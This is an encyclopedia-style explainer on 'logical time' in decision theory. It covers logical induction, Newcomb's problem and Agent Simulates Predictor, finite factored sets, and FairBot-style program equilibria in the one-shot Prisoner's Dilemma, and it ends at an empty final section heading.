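# Logical time: ordering facts by computation and proof in decision theory

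## What logical time means and where the term came from

In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, logical time is an informal ordering of facts and computations in which one comes before another if the second depends on the first, regardless of when either occurs. Abram Demski, posting as abramdemski (2018), introduced the idea with a game of chess in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*. A player thinks of moving a bishop, plays the game out in her head, finds that she loses a few moves later, and leaves the bishop where it is. The real game depends on the outcome of the imagined one, so it is logically later. It is also later by the clock, since the player thinks before she moves. But the logical order doesn't depend on the clock, because the result of the imagined game follows from the position and the rules and doesn't happen at any particular time.

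The outcome of that imagined line is a logical fact, a truth determined by mathematics or by how a program runs, which a reasoner may not yet have worked out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. Someone may know the program but not its input, which was set by a coin toss she didn't see, so she has to look at the coin to find out. Or she may know exactly what the program does, such as compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, but not have done the calculation. This second kind, called logical uncertainty, is due to limited computation, and she can resolve it by thinking, without any new observation.

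Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. A Bayesian is a reasoner whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and who revises them on evidence by Bayes' theorem. Such a reasoner can never give a statement less probability than another statement that implies it. In standard logic, a true statement follows from any statement. So if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum.

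Garrabrant and colleagues' remedy is the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and improves them as it computes longer. Each probability acts as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Roughly, an algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can generate in a reasonable (polynomial) time makes unlimited profits against its prices while risking a limited sum. The paper contains an algorithm that meets this condition and proofs of the condition's consequences. For instance, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a remote digit of pi is a 7, if nobody has a quick way of guessing such digits. The paper's algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

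Two characters in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) help show why a theory of choice needs logical time. Alexei plays a video game. He is outside the game, can hold all of it in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and cannot model all of it, and her action is one more fact in it. Some of the facts around her feed into her reasoning and others result from it, a difference Alexei can ignore.

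### Origin of the term

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the phrase "logical time" on 10 July 2018 in a short post, *Bayesian Probability is for things that are Space-like Separated from You*, only to contrast it with physical time. Demski, a colleague at the institute, wrote a post about the idea on 20 September 2018 and added the description of logical time as the order in which things are proved.

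Neither of them claims to have invented the term. abramdemski traces it to a conference call with Daniel Demski, Alex Mennan "and perhaps Corey Staten and Evan Lloyd", but does not remember exactly who was there or who said it first. A commenter called dranorter, who writes as one of the group, gave what the comment calls the original motivating example, a variant of Parfit's hitchhiker. In that puzzle, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he believes the traveller's promise to pay on reaching town. In the variant, the driver is Paul Ekman, the psychologist known for reading faces, who has already caught you lying, and you want a second chance. Repeating the promise is useless, because you are the same person who had to lie a moment ago. You have to show that you have changed by taking in what happened to logically earlier versions of yourself: one who rode and didn't pay, and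 a later one who died in the desert because Ekman had learned from the first. You also have to show that no amount of thinking during the drive will change your mind again. According to dranorter, the group was wary of the term at first, but liked it partly because it fitted this sort of signalling so well.

Gordon Seidoh Worley, another commenter, objected to the name straight away. He found "logical" an odd word for the idea and preferred "functional". Demski kept "logical" because he wanted the paradox that logical truth is timeless and yet proofs have to come in some order.

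Demski also warned readers not to take logical time too seriously, calling it an "intuition pump", an aid to thinking about which logical facts depend on which. He discouraged attempts to define it formally, except through formal theories of logical causality, arguing that the notion of time adds nothing to those theories. Demski and Garrabrant both wrote about logical time, but their *Embedded Agency*, published a year later, discusses logical uncertainty, predictors and self-reference at length without using the term. Logical time is also distinct from the logical clocks of distributed computing, which Leslie Lamport used to order events on a network of machines by the messages that pass between them.

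### Past, future and space-like separation

Garrabrant's definitions start from a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for a fact and each arrow runs from a fact to another that depends on it directly. They treat the world as such a network and you as one of its nodes. Another node is in your past if a path of arrows leads from it to you, in your future if a path leads from you to it, and space-like separated from you if no path runs either way. "Space-like separated" comes from relativity, where it describes two events too far apart for any signal to pass between them.

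Suppose a bookmaker offers you odds on whether a certain digit of pi, further out than anyone has yet computed, is even. A computer will work it out tonight. The network has five nodes: the odds, your stake, the digit, the payout, and the odds the bookmaker offers the next customer. An arrow runs from the odds to your stake, because you read the odds before deciding. The odds, your stake and the digit each have an arrow to the payout. Your stake also has an arrow to the next customer's odds, because the bookmaker adjusts them after seeing what you did. With your stake as the "you" node, the odds are in your past, and the payout and the next customer's odds are in your future.

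The digit is space-like separated from you. It has always had its value, so in the ordinary sense it came before the bet, but neither of you affects the other. Someone computing every value in the network could work out the digit and your stake in either order and get the same answers. If the computer instead finishes early and you read the result before staking, pi is unchanged, but the network gains an arrow from the digit to you, which puts the digit in your past.

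Garrabrant describes the past as what you observe and the future as what you control, though control in this sense doesn't imply that you like the result. Space-like nodes, such as the digit, still matter even though you neither observe nor control them. The payout is in both your future and the digit's future, so a good estimate of the digit gives you a good estimate of what you stand to win.

### Facts that depend on what you believe

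These definitions were meant to identify where Bayesian probability has a justification. One standard defence of it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) surveys, is a dominance argument. It holds that a set of beliefs is irrational if some other set would do better in every possible state of the world. Beliefs can be scored by squared error, the sum of the squared gaps between each probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). A forecaster who gives 0.2 to rain tomorrow and 0.2 to no rain breaks the rule that the two must sum to 1. Her error is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 whether or not it rains. With 0.5 and 0.5, it would have been 0.5 in either case. For every pair that breaks the rule, some pair that obeys it has a lower error in both cases.

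All of this assumes that the weather doesn't change when the forecaster changes her mind about it. That assumption is safe for rain, but Garrabrant argues that it fails for anything in your logical future. The test case is a sentence about your own beliefs: "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence."

If you assign a probability *p* below 1/2, the sentence is true and you lose (1 − *p*)², which is more than 1/4. If *p* is 1/2 or above, the sentence is false and you lose *p*², which is at least 1/4. So you always lose at least 1/4, and you lose exactly that only when *p* = 1/2. An onlooker who sees your forecast can answer 1 if the sentence is true or 0 if it is false, and lose nothing. She can do this without being cleverer than you because, in logical time, the truth of the sentence comes after your forecast but before her answer.

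Following the dominance argument can increase your loss here, as you can see by scoring the sentence together with its denial. Among pairs that sum to 1, the best is 1/2 and 1/2, with a loss of 1/2. The pair 1/2 and 1 doesn't sum to 1 but loses only 1/4, because at *p* = 1/2 the sentence is false and its denial true. Someone who accepts the dominance argument would move from this pair to, say, 1/4 and 3/4. With the truth held fixed, that lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.125 if the sentence is false, and from 1.25 to 1.125 if it is true. But lowering *p* to 1/4 makes the sentence true, so the loss rises from 0.25 to 1.125.

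Such sentences also cause trouble outside formal logic. A commenter on Garrabrant's post had run into the same problem in a workshop game where players bet on a small prediction market and the organisers told them that honesty was the best strategy. Honesty stops being the best strategy if the market is on "the last bet on this market will be under 50%". Demski and Garrabrant give an example without probabilities, in which a map shows a road still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and then build the road to make the map wrong.

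Logical inductors must assign probabilities to these sentences too, because their formal language can describe the inductor itself. Garrabrant suggested that this may be why they do not feel entirely Bayesian. *Logical Induction* fixes a threshold, such as 80%, and considers for each day a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor's probability for it on that day is below the threshold. The paper proves that these probabilities converge to the threshold. Each probability acts as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the share would be certain to pay a dollar and traders would buy; if it were clearly above, the share would be worthless and they would sell. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on, and the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to near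 80%. After the day has passed, anyone with enough computing power can work out that day's price and settle the sentence, like the onlooker with your forecast.

This is a good answer to paradox, but an agent that treated the sentence as something it controls would act differently. A forecaster who announced 0.79 every day would make every sentence true, with a squared error of about 0.044 each time. Forecasts that stay near 0.8 and come true four times in five have an average squared error of about 0.16. The inductor cannot settle at 0.79, because traders would buy a sure dollar for 79 cents. The theorem also applies only in the long run, and the known bounds on how soon inductors reach this behaviour are poor.

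### Objections

Garrabrant's post treated everything in your past as known to you and concluded that the past needs no probabilities. One commenter called the whole post wrong and gave the counterexample of a coin that someone flips in front of you and covers before it lands. The flip is in your past, but you don't know how it came up. The definitions can handle this case by splitting the partly observed fact in two. You saw that the flip took place, so that fact is in your past. Which side is up has had no effect on you, so that fact counts as space-like separated.

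In other cases, the known and unknown parts of the past do not separate cleanly. Suppose someone picks a coin's bias at random, flips the coin many times and shows you some of the results. The bias affects the flips and the flips affect you, so the bias is in your past, yet you never learn exactly what it is. Someone replying in the thread raised this case and conceded the point, and the post had already expressed doubt that facts can always be split this way. This weakens the slogan in the title. Bayesian probability still handles the hidden bias very well, because the bias does not depend on what you believe about it. For example, if every bias was equally likely at the start, the chance of heads after seven heads in ten flips is 2/3. The argument about the future requires only that the past be independent of your beliefs in this way.

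The same commenter objected that most of the future doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, since the Sun will expand and engulf the Earth on the same date regardless. This objection confuses two kinds of time. The Sun's expansion is in your future by the clock, but no arrow leads from you to it, so it is not in your future in Garrabrant's sense.

A better objection is that Bayesian theory can deal with belief-dependent facts by including the agent in the model. This clearly works for the onlooker, who conditions on your forecast and gets the answer, but it causes a problem for the agent. Suppose you obey the laws of probability and also know your own forecast exactly. Then you know whether it is below 1/2, so you must give the sentence probability 1 or 0. But the sentence is false if you give it 1 and true if you give it 0. You can avoid this contradiction by being slightly unsure of your own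 forecast, as logical inductors are. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor learns to judge correctly whether its own probability lies in a given range, except within a small margin at the edges of the range, and the paradoxical sentences push the probability to an edge.

The last objection concerns facts that really are space-like separated. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and flip a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, wiping her memory in between, and ask her at each waking how likely heads is. Her best answer is 1/3 if she is scored by squared error at every waking, and 1/2 if she is scored once per experiment. In the comments on abramdemski's *Complete Class* (2018), a post about another dominance-style defence of Bayesian decision theory, the user cousin_it pointed out that the coin is space-like separated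 from Beauty, yet its "probability" varies with what she values. Demski replied that the disagreement did not depend on this. Whether the numbers are called probabilities or weights for how much one cares about each outcome, the case for them still rests on comparing options while holding the state of the world fixed, and Garrabrant rejects that step for things under your control. Demski was not sure that Garrabrant's claim made sense either, and thought the real question was whether theorems of this type still hold in a logical setting that allows self-referential sentences.

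## Ordering facts by proof, and the problem of predictors

In his 2018 post, Demski illustrates logical time with a toy model in which a program proves every theorem of some logical system, starting with those that have the shortest proofs. A fact's time is the moment its proof appears. The proof that 7 is prime appears early because it is short, while the proof that the nineteen-digit number 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime appears later. The theorems include facts about what programs output, since a step-by-step record of a program's run proves its output. So if an agent is a program, its decision has a time too.

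This order is cruder than the order of dependence. In the bookmaker example, neither the digit of pi nor your stake depends on the other, but a list has to put one of them first. The list also changes if you change the axioms, because a fact with a very long proof in one system may have a short proof in another.

The list also shows why, as Demski said, logical time adds nothing to a formal theory. The list suggests a rule for logical counterfactuals, which are questions about what would be true if a program gave a different output than it actually does. Under this rule, every theorem that appears before the agent's decision stays fixed, and later ones can change. That rule is already a theory of counterfactuals, and you can state it using proof lengths without mentioning time. Whether it is a good rule depends on whether the agent has no control over the facts with shorter proofs, which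 is hardest to settle when predictors are involved.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known puzzle about predictors is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

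| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Timeless Decision Theory*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the causal argument for taking both boxes. The predictor has already made its forecast, so your choice cannot affect what is in the closed box. Whatever that box contains, taking both pays $1,000 more. The argument for taking only the closed box is that people who do so leave with a million dollars.

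The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for this. Nozick gave no success rate in his original version and, according to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice you make. If you treat your choice as evidence of the forecast, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average and taking both is worth $1,001,000 − *p* × $1,000,000. Taking one box is better when *p* is above 50.05%.

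Logical time gives a reason to take one box. The predictor filled the box before you decided, but what it put there depends on its forecast, and the forecast depends on how your reasoning turns out. The outcome of your reasoning is therefore logically earlier than the contents of the box.

### An agent that simulates its predictor

This only helps an agent that can tell the forecast depends on it. In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a variant, now called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent's extra computing power prevents it from seeing this. The predictor reasons in general terms about the agent's design instead of simulating the agent in detail, while the agent can simulate the predictor completely.

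Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, turned this into a formal model. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015), the LessWrong user orthonormal worked through a version with two standard logical systems. The weaker is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for whole numbers, and the stronger is ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that all the theorems of PA are true, but PA cannot even prove that ZFC is free of contradictions.

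Suppose the predictor searches all ZFC proofs of up to a million characters. If it finds a proof that the agent will take one box, it puts $1,000,000 in the box. Otherwise, it leaves the box empty. The agent searches all PA proofs, however long. It looks first for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one. No real computer could search infinitely many proofs, but the result is the same in Slepnev's version, where the agent has a much higher limit than the predictor's.

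The predictor's search is huge but finite. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10^1,000,000 strings of the maximum length. Still, a long enough PA proof can record the whole search, so the agent can prove what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both pays $1,001,000, and takes both. If it is empty, the agent finds no proof that either action pays $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, then finds a proof that taking both pays $1,000, and again takes both.

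The argument in the last paragraph is short because it relies on the agent's design and doesn't go through either search. It assumes that PA never proves anything false, which ZFC can prove. So there is a ZFC proof, well under a million characters long, that the agent takes both boxes. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. A trivial program that always takes only the closed box would have received $1,000,000, because the predictor could easily have proved that it would do so.

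The agent goes wrong because it orders facts by their PA proofs. In PA, the contents of the box come first, because the agent acts on what its simulation shows, so the predictor seems earlier and out of the agent's control. To see that the forecast depends on its choice, the agent would have to trust the predictor's ZFC proofs, which it has no grounds to do in PA. In ZFC, the proof of the agent's action comes first, and the box is empty as a result. Demski points out that we can see from outside both this loop and that agents who act as if they control the predictor could do better.

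Orthonormal also swapped the two logics, so that the agent searches ZFC proofs up to some large limit and the predictor searches all PA proofs. The agent can prove that the forecast will be right, because PA's theorems are true and PA has a proof of anything a finite program does. It can then prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000, finds no proof of anything better, and gets the million. It earns a thousand times as much as the agent in the first case, although it searches far fewer proofs than its predictor. A companion post, *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, gets the same two outcomes when the agent and predictor each have a hypothetical device that answers questions no computer can, so the problem doesn't depend on a particular limit on proof length.

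A commenter on orthonormal's post raised a possible defence of the agent that takes both boxes. For all that agent can prove, ZFC is inconsistent and the forecast is worthless, so perhaps taking both is right. But the commenter also noted that the agent proves that taking one box would pay $0 and has no proof that it would pay $1,000,000. This is a serious problem, because an agent that doesn't know whether to trust the predictor should be unsure what taking one box would pay, and this agent instead reaches a definite, wrong answer.

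### Merging proof length and logical strength

Demski describes this as a case of two-dimensional logical time. The agent is later in one dimension, proof length, because it can read longer proofs, while the predictor is later in the other, logical strength, because it has stronger axioms. Demski thinks the puzzle is possible because neither is later overall.

Logical induction merges the two dimensions into a single scale of computing time, because longer computation does roughly the same job as stronger axioms. A logical inductor that works from PA never proves that ZFC is consistent, but it can learn this much as people do, from the absence of contradictions. *Logical Induction* proves that, for any stronger theory that is consistent, an inductor comes to expect no contradiction up to any computable length of proof. It also eventually learns to predict what stronger logics would predict.

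An agent and a predictor can still forecast each other accurately, even though one of them has to come first. An inductor that has run for a short time can forecast an agent with far more computing power by looking at what similar agents did in similar situations, as long as the agent has settled into a reliable pattern. But the early predictor can't be certain of its forecast unless it runs the agent's whole computation. Demski concludes that this uncertainty breaks the loop, because the late agent always adds a little information that the forecast did not contain.

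This is right about the order of the computations, since the forecast and the choice are different facts and the forecast is computed first. But the choice still affects the odds. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, by the same calculation as before. An agent that works out the forecast and then treats it as fixed will still take both boxes. Logical time is about dependence, and the forecast depends on the agent's general pattern of behaviour while the agent's action may depend on the forecast, so the loop remains. Removing it requires separating the pattern from the particular action. Demski was tentative too, and in the same post left open whether prediction makes logical time loopy.

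### Abstraction as a way out of loops

Garrabrant proposed a separation of this kind in MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021). He too took Newcomb's problem as a hint that there is a logical time besides physical time, but he noted that we don't know where logical time comes from or how to learn it, and that it seems to contain loops. He set the first difficulty aside and worked on the loops.

The loops appear because physical and logical time are entangled. Someone simulating Newcomb's problem atom by atom would see the boxes filled before you decided, which is a useful order for a physicist. But you are made of some of those atoms, and you shouldn't decide as though you were helpless to change anything. One response is to give the physicist and the agent separate notions of "before" and "after". Garrabrant accepts this but doesn't think it is enough. When two FairBots, programs that cooperate if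 they can prove the other will, cooperate with each other, the loop seems to be an important part of what happens.

His main hope was abstraction. An agent chooses by thinking about the consequences of its action, so the consequences seem to cause the action that causes them. But the agent uses a coarse model of the consequences. The model comes before the choice, and the choice comes before the full consequences. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem a coarse model of your action comes before the filling of the boxes, and the full action comes after.

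In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan asked what detail is missing from the forecast if the predictor is always right. Garrabrant answered that this version has no real loop. The fact of what you do sits at one point in logical time, and both the filling of the boxes and your choice follow from it. It feels like a loop only because physical time runs the other way. Real loops arise when you can also simulate the predictor and see forecasts of yourself, as in Agent Simulates Predictor. Those forecasts must omit something, because your whole computation cannot fit inside itself and because you could see a forecast and do the opposite.

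### Why causal graphs are not enough

Garrabrant needs the coarse description of an action to come before the detailed one. The usual tool for this would be a causal graph of the kind Judea Pearl developed, a network of nodes and arrows like the one in the bookmaker example. But the coarse description is a function of the detailed one, since if you know everything about an action, you know whether it was "one box" or "both". So the natural arrow runs from detailed to coarse. You could reverse the arrow, but then you could also add a second copy of the coarse variable after the detailed one. The two copies would carry the same information, and the graph would give you no reason to treat either as the earlier one.

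Graphs also get the statistics wrong when one variable is a function of another. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a list of numbers, their average, and a third variable equal to the average plus random noise. These could be the energies of the particles in a gas, the temperature, and the reading on an imperfect thermometer. Once you know the temperature, also knowing the energies doesn't help you predict the reading. Knowing the temperature doesn't help if you already know all the energies, because you can calculate it from them. In a causal graph, these two independences would together imply that the energies and the temperature, taken jointly, are independent of the reading. They aren't, so no causal graph shows exactly the right independences.

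### Finite factored sets

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) replaced the graph with a set of possible worlds. A variable is any way of dividing the worlds into groups, so you can think of it as a question with one answer in each world. A factorization is a set of basic questions, called factors, such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one world. A finite factored set is a finite set of worlds together with a factorization.

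The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable is before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the other's history contains additional factors. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. Orthogonal variables are statistically independent under any probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another.

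Suppose one bit is a message, and a second, independent bit is 1 if someone makes an error copying it. The copy is the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. There are four worlds, and the message and the error are the factors. The history of the message is {message}, the history of the error is {error}, and the history of the copy is {message, error}. So the message and the error are both strictly before the copy, and neither is before the other.

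You could instead have chosen the message and the copy as the factors, which would make the error the last of the three. You can use statistics to decide between the two choices. Suppose the message is 1 with probability 90%, and copying goes wrong 20% of the time whether the message is 0 or 1. The chance of an error is then about 3% if the copy reads 1 and 69% if it reads 0. The error is therefore independent of the message but not of the copy, and Garrabrant proves that in such a case the message must be strictly before the copy, even without timestamps. Pearl's method could not have found the direction from the message and the copy alone.

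The definitions also order abstractions as Garrabrant wanted. A coarse version of a variable never depends on more factors than the detailed version, so it is never later. Suppose the factors in Newcomb's problem are your choice (one box or both) and the hand you use. A perfect predictor needs only the choice, so the contents of the closed box have the history {choice}, while a full description of your action has the history {choice, hand}. The contents depend on your choice but still come strictly before the full action. The choice alone has the same history as the contents, which fits Garrabrant's answer to Filan that the two are at a single point in logical time.

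However, this works only if the forecast is a coarse version of the action, and a forecast that can be wrong is not a coarse version of it. If we add a third factor for the predictor's error, the contents have the history {choice, error}. This isn't contained in {choice, hand}, so the contents are no longer before the full action. Filan raised the same difficulty in the AXRP interview, and Garrabrant agreed that models are not strictly functions of reality. He replied that we never analyse a system in full detail. Two calculators can disagree if one is faulty, but a high-level model can still treat their answers as the same. That is reasonable for a very reliable predictor, but it fits badly with Demski's way out of the loop, which depends on the predictor's errors.

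Garrabrant also uses factored sets to define when an agent observes a fact. The agent's choice must be orthogonal to the fact, and if the fact is false, the choice must make no difference to anything the agent cares about. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can see the money but doesn't observe it in this sense, because the contents of the boxes depend on its choice. The same would apply to the agent that simulates its predictor, which mistakenly treated the result of the simulation as an ordinary observation.

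So finite factored sets solve a problem about representation. They put coarse and detailed variables in one model, order them, and sometimes let us infer that order from statistics. Garrabrant says only that they might be used to untangle loops. They don't explain where logical time comes from, a question that *Saving Time* set aside. One could try to infer logical time from the probabilities that a logical inductor gives to mathematical sentences, but Garrabrant calls the theory "far from ready" for this.

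A major obstacle is the case of two fair bits. If the message and the error are each 1 with probability one half, then any two of the message, the error and the copy are independent, although together they determine the third. There is no way to tell from the statistics which one is derived, and no factored set makes all three pairs orthogonal. This is likely to come up often in logical induction. For example, an inductor will give about even odds that one remote digit of pi is odd, that another is odd, and that the two differ in parity. The theory is also limited to finite sets, while there are infinitely many mathematical sentences. Garrabrant notes that history isn't well defined for infinite factored sets in general.

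### An order on partial information

*Against Time in Agent Models* (johnswentworth, 2022) argues that events in a system spread out in space have only a partial order. In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov suggested another way to read logical time, as an order on partial information about a computation, using a branch of mathematics called domain theory. One state of information is later than another if it contains everything in the other and possibly more. If a program is printing the digits of pi, "3.14" is later than "3.1". An agent would reason only with statements that stay true as information grows, such as "the program has printed at least three digits", and not "the program has not stopped yet".

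The aim was to let an agent reason from the moment of its decision without using anything from its logical future. Demski asked why statements should have to stay true, and how the idea compared with finite factored sets. Nesov replied that if they did, what an agent knows would remain valid as it makes further decisions. He didn't make the comparison, and admitted to having "just a sense of direction and a lot of theory to study".

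## One-off games treated as repeated games

Standard game theory contains a loop like the one in Newcomb's problem. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, which seems to put every player after every other in logical time. The 2018 post by abramdemski describes a more orderly way for players to reason about each other.

Suppose you want to predict what the other player in a game will do, but you can't simulate all of her reasoning. You look instead at similar games that are small enough to work through, including the same game between versions of you both with less time to think. Your choice depends on how those games turn out, so they are logically earlier than yours. The players in them can look at simpler games, which are earlier still. So even a game you play only once has a history, like the latest round of a repeated game, and you can use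 strategies that respond to it.

This matters most in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players either cooperates or defects. Your payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gets you more whatever the other player does, so in a single game both players defect and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. In repeated play they can do better with tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Demski argues that agents who are aware of logical time can play tit-for-tat in a single game. The versions of the players who have barely thought about the game cooperate, the versions who have thought a little longer see this and copy it, and so on up to the real players.

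### What takes the place of the discount factor

Cooperation in repeated play is stable only if the players care enough about the future. The discount factor, δ, is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. Suppose the other player uses permanent punishment (grim trigger), which means she cooperates until you defect and then defects forever. Cooperating in every round is worth 3/(1 − δ) to you. Defecting gets you 5 now and 1 in each later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. Tit-for-tat is more forgiving, so cooperation requires a higher δ. If you defect once and then go back to cooperating, you gain 2 now and lose 3 in the next round, so δ has to be at least 2/3.

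Demski doesn't specify what corresponds to the discount factor δ in logical time. The imagined rounds have no payoffs, so there is nothing to discount. If you knew that your choice was the real one and that nobody would take it into account, you would gain by defecting, as in any one-off game.

In a related setting, *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) proves that a one-off game between two AI agents is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game if the agents may first see a simulation of themselves playing it. A device shows them this simulation with probability *p*. The simulated agents have the same device, so they may see a simulation too, and so on. Only the real agents' moves earn payoffs, but no agent can tell whether it is real. The equivalent repeated game has discount factor *p*, and its first round corresponds to the deepest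 simulation.

You can check this with the payoffs above. An agent about to move is real with probability 1 − *p*. If everyone uses permanent punishment and nobody has defected so far, cooperating yields 3. Defecting yields 5 if the agent is real. If it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and punish, so the real payoff is 1. The average payoff from defecting is 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, which is no more than 3 when *p* is at least 1/2. If the device runs 99% of the time, defecting yields an average of only 1.04.

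This suggests that the counterpart of δ is the probability that a later version of the game will depend on your choice. But Kovarik and colleagues build that probability into the device, and agents who only think about each other have no such device. The result also holds only if the agents are unsure whether they are real. If the simulated agents have no device of their own, anyone who sees a simulation knows that she is real, and mutual defection is again the only equilibrium outcome. An agent in Demski's picture may well know that it is playing the real game, so what gives it a reason to cooperate is still an open question.

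### Bad equilibria, and teaching while learning

Repeated play also makes bad outcomes stable. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on her, which is 1 here. For example, two players could defect in nine rounds out of ten and cooperate in the tenth, with permanent punishment for anyone who breaks the pattern. They would average 1.2 each, and neither could gain by deviating if δ is above about 0.93. Stable outcomes can also be unfair. In Daniel Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the game theorist Oesterheld describes one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, they would average 1.8 and 3.8. The first player accepts this because the second threatens to defect all the time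 otherwise. Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium.

So if a single game is really a repeated one, rational play could lead to almost any outcome. Demski traces this to a difficulty that *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) illustrates with the following game. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
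|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down always gives the row player 1 more than Up. But if she keeps playing Down, the column player learns to answer with Left, and she gets 2. If she keeps playing Up, he learns to answer with Right, and she gets 3. Playing the move that looks worse teaches him to respond in a way that is better for them both. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning about another player cannot be separated from teaching that player. They also criticise "no regret", a common standard for learning methods, under which a learner must do at least as well as any fixed action would have done against the moves the other player actually made. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this standard requires constant defection because it ignores how the learner's moves affect the other player's.

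Agents that rely on logical induction make a similar mistake. Demski reports that they converge, more or less, to correlated equilibria with each other. In a correlated equilibrium, the players follow shared signals, such as traffic lights, and nobody gains by ignoring the signals while the others obey. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always gives a higher payoff, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. These agents learn from many logically earlier games, but each considers only the payoff from its own decision, and does worse on that decision as a result. Tit-for-tat therefore requires an agent both to have a history and to see its choice as something that later players will learn from.

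Playing the repeated game over and over to learn the best way to play it doesn't help either. Demski points out that this just creates a longer repeated game, unless the players forget what they learned, which would defeat the purpose of the repetition.

### FairBot as permanent punishment

Some programs can cooperate in a single game. Suppose the players submit programs to play for them, and each program can read the other's code. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it may seem that they would get stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other.

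Filan and Oesterheld explain this with Löb's theorem, under which a logical system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Here S is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can establish this from the FairBots' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. The argument still works if each program searches only for proofs up to a maximum length, as long as both limits are high enough.

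In 2019 Demski noticed that a standard method of calculating what such programs do resembles a repeated game. The calculation runs in rounds, and a statement counts as provable in one round if it was true in every earlier round. So FairBot cooperates in the first round, which has no earlier rounds, and continues as long as the other program has always cooperated. This amounts to permanent punishment, because a single defection by the other program makes FairBot defect in every later round. The programs' actual moves are the ones that eventually stop changing from round to round.

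The table also includes two programs from *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, a January 2024 post. RaifBot defects if it can prove that the other program will defect, and otherwise cooperates. ContrarianBot defects if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise cooperates. C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
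| FairBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot and a constant defector | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| RaifBot and RaifBot | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| ContrarianBot and ContrarianBot | D, D | C, C | C, C |

Two RaifBots defect against each other, even though RaifBot sounds more generous than FairBot because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Each RaifBot searches for a proof of defection, and these searches make both defect. As with the many equilibria in the folk theorem, the programmer has to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy a program looks for.

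The comparison with repeated play isn't perfect. In a real repeated game, a player who uses permanent punishment gets 0 in the first round against a constant defector. FairBot has no such loss, because only the settled moves earn payoffs. For the same reason, the other program gains nothing from a brief advantage before the punishment begins, as if δ were 1.

Demski tentatively extended the idea to uncertain agents, whose expectations would summarise how similar situations turned out in the logical past. He found it "a bit frustrating" that their policies would have to depend on overall statistics and not on particular rounds. Tit-for-tat, for instance, depends on what happened in the previous round.

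### Memory and a shared clock

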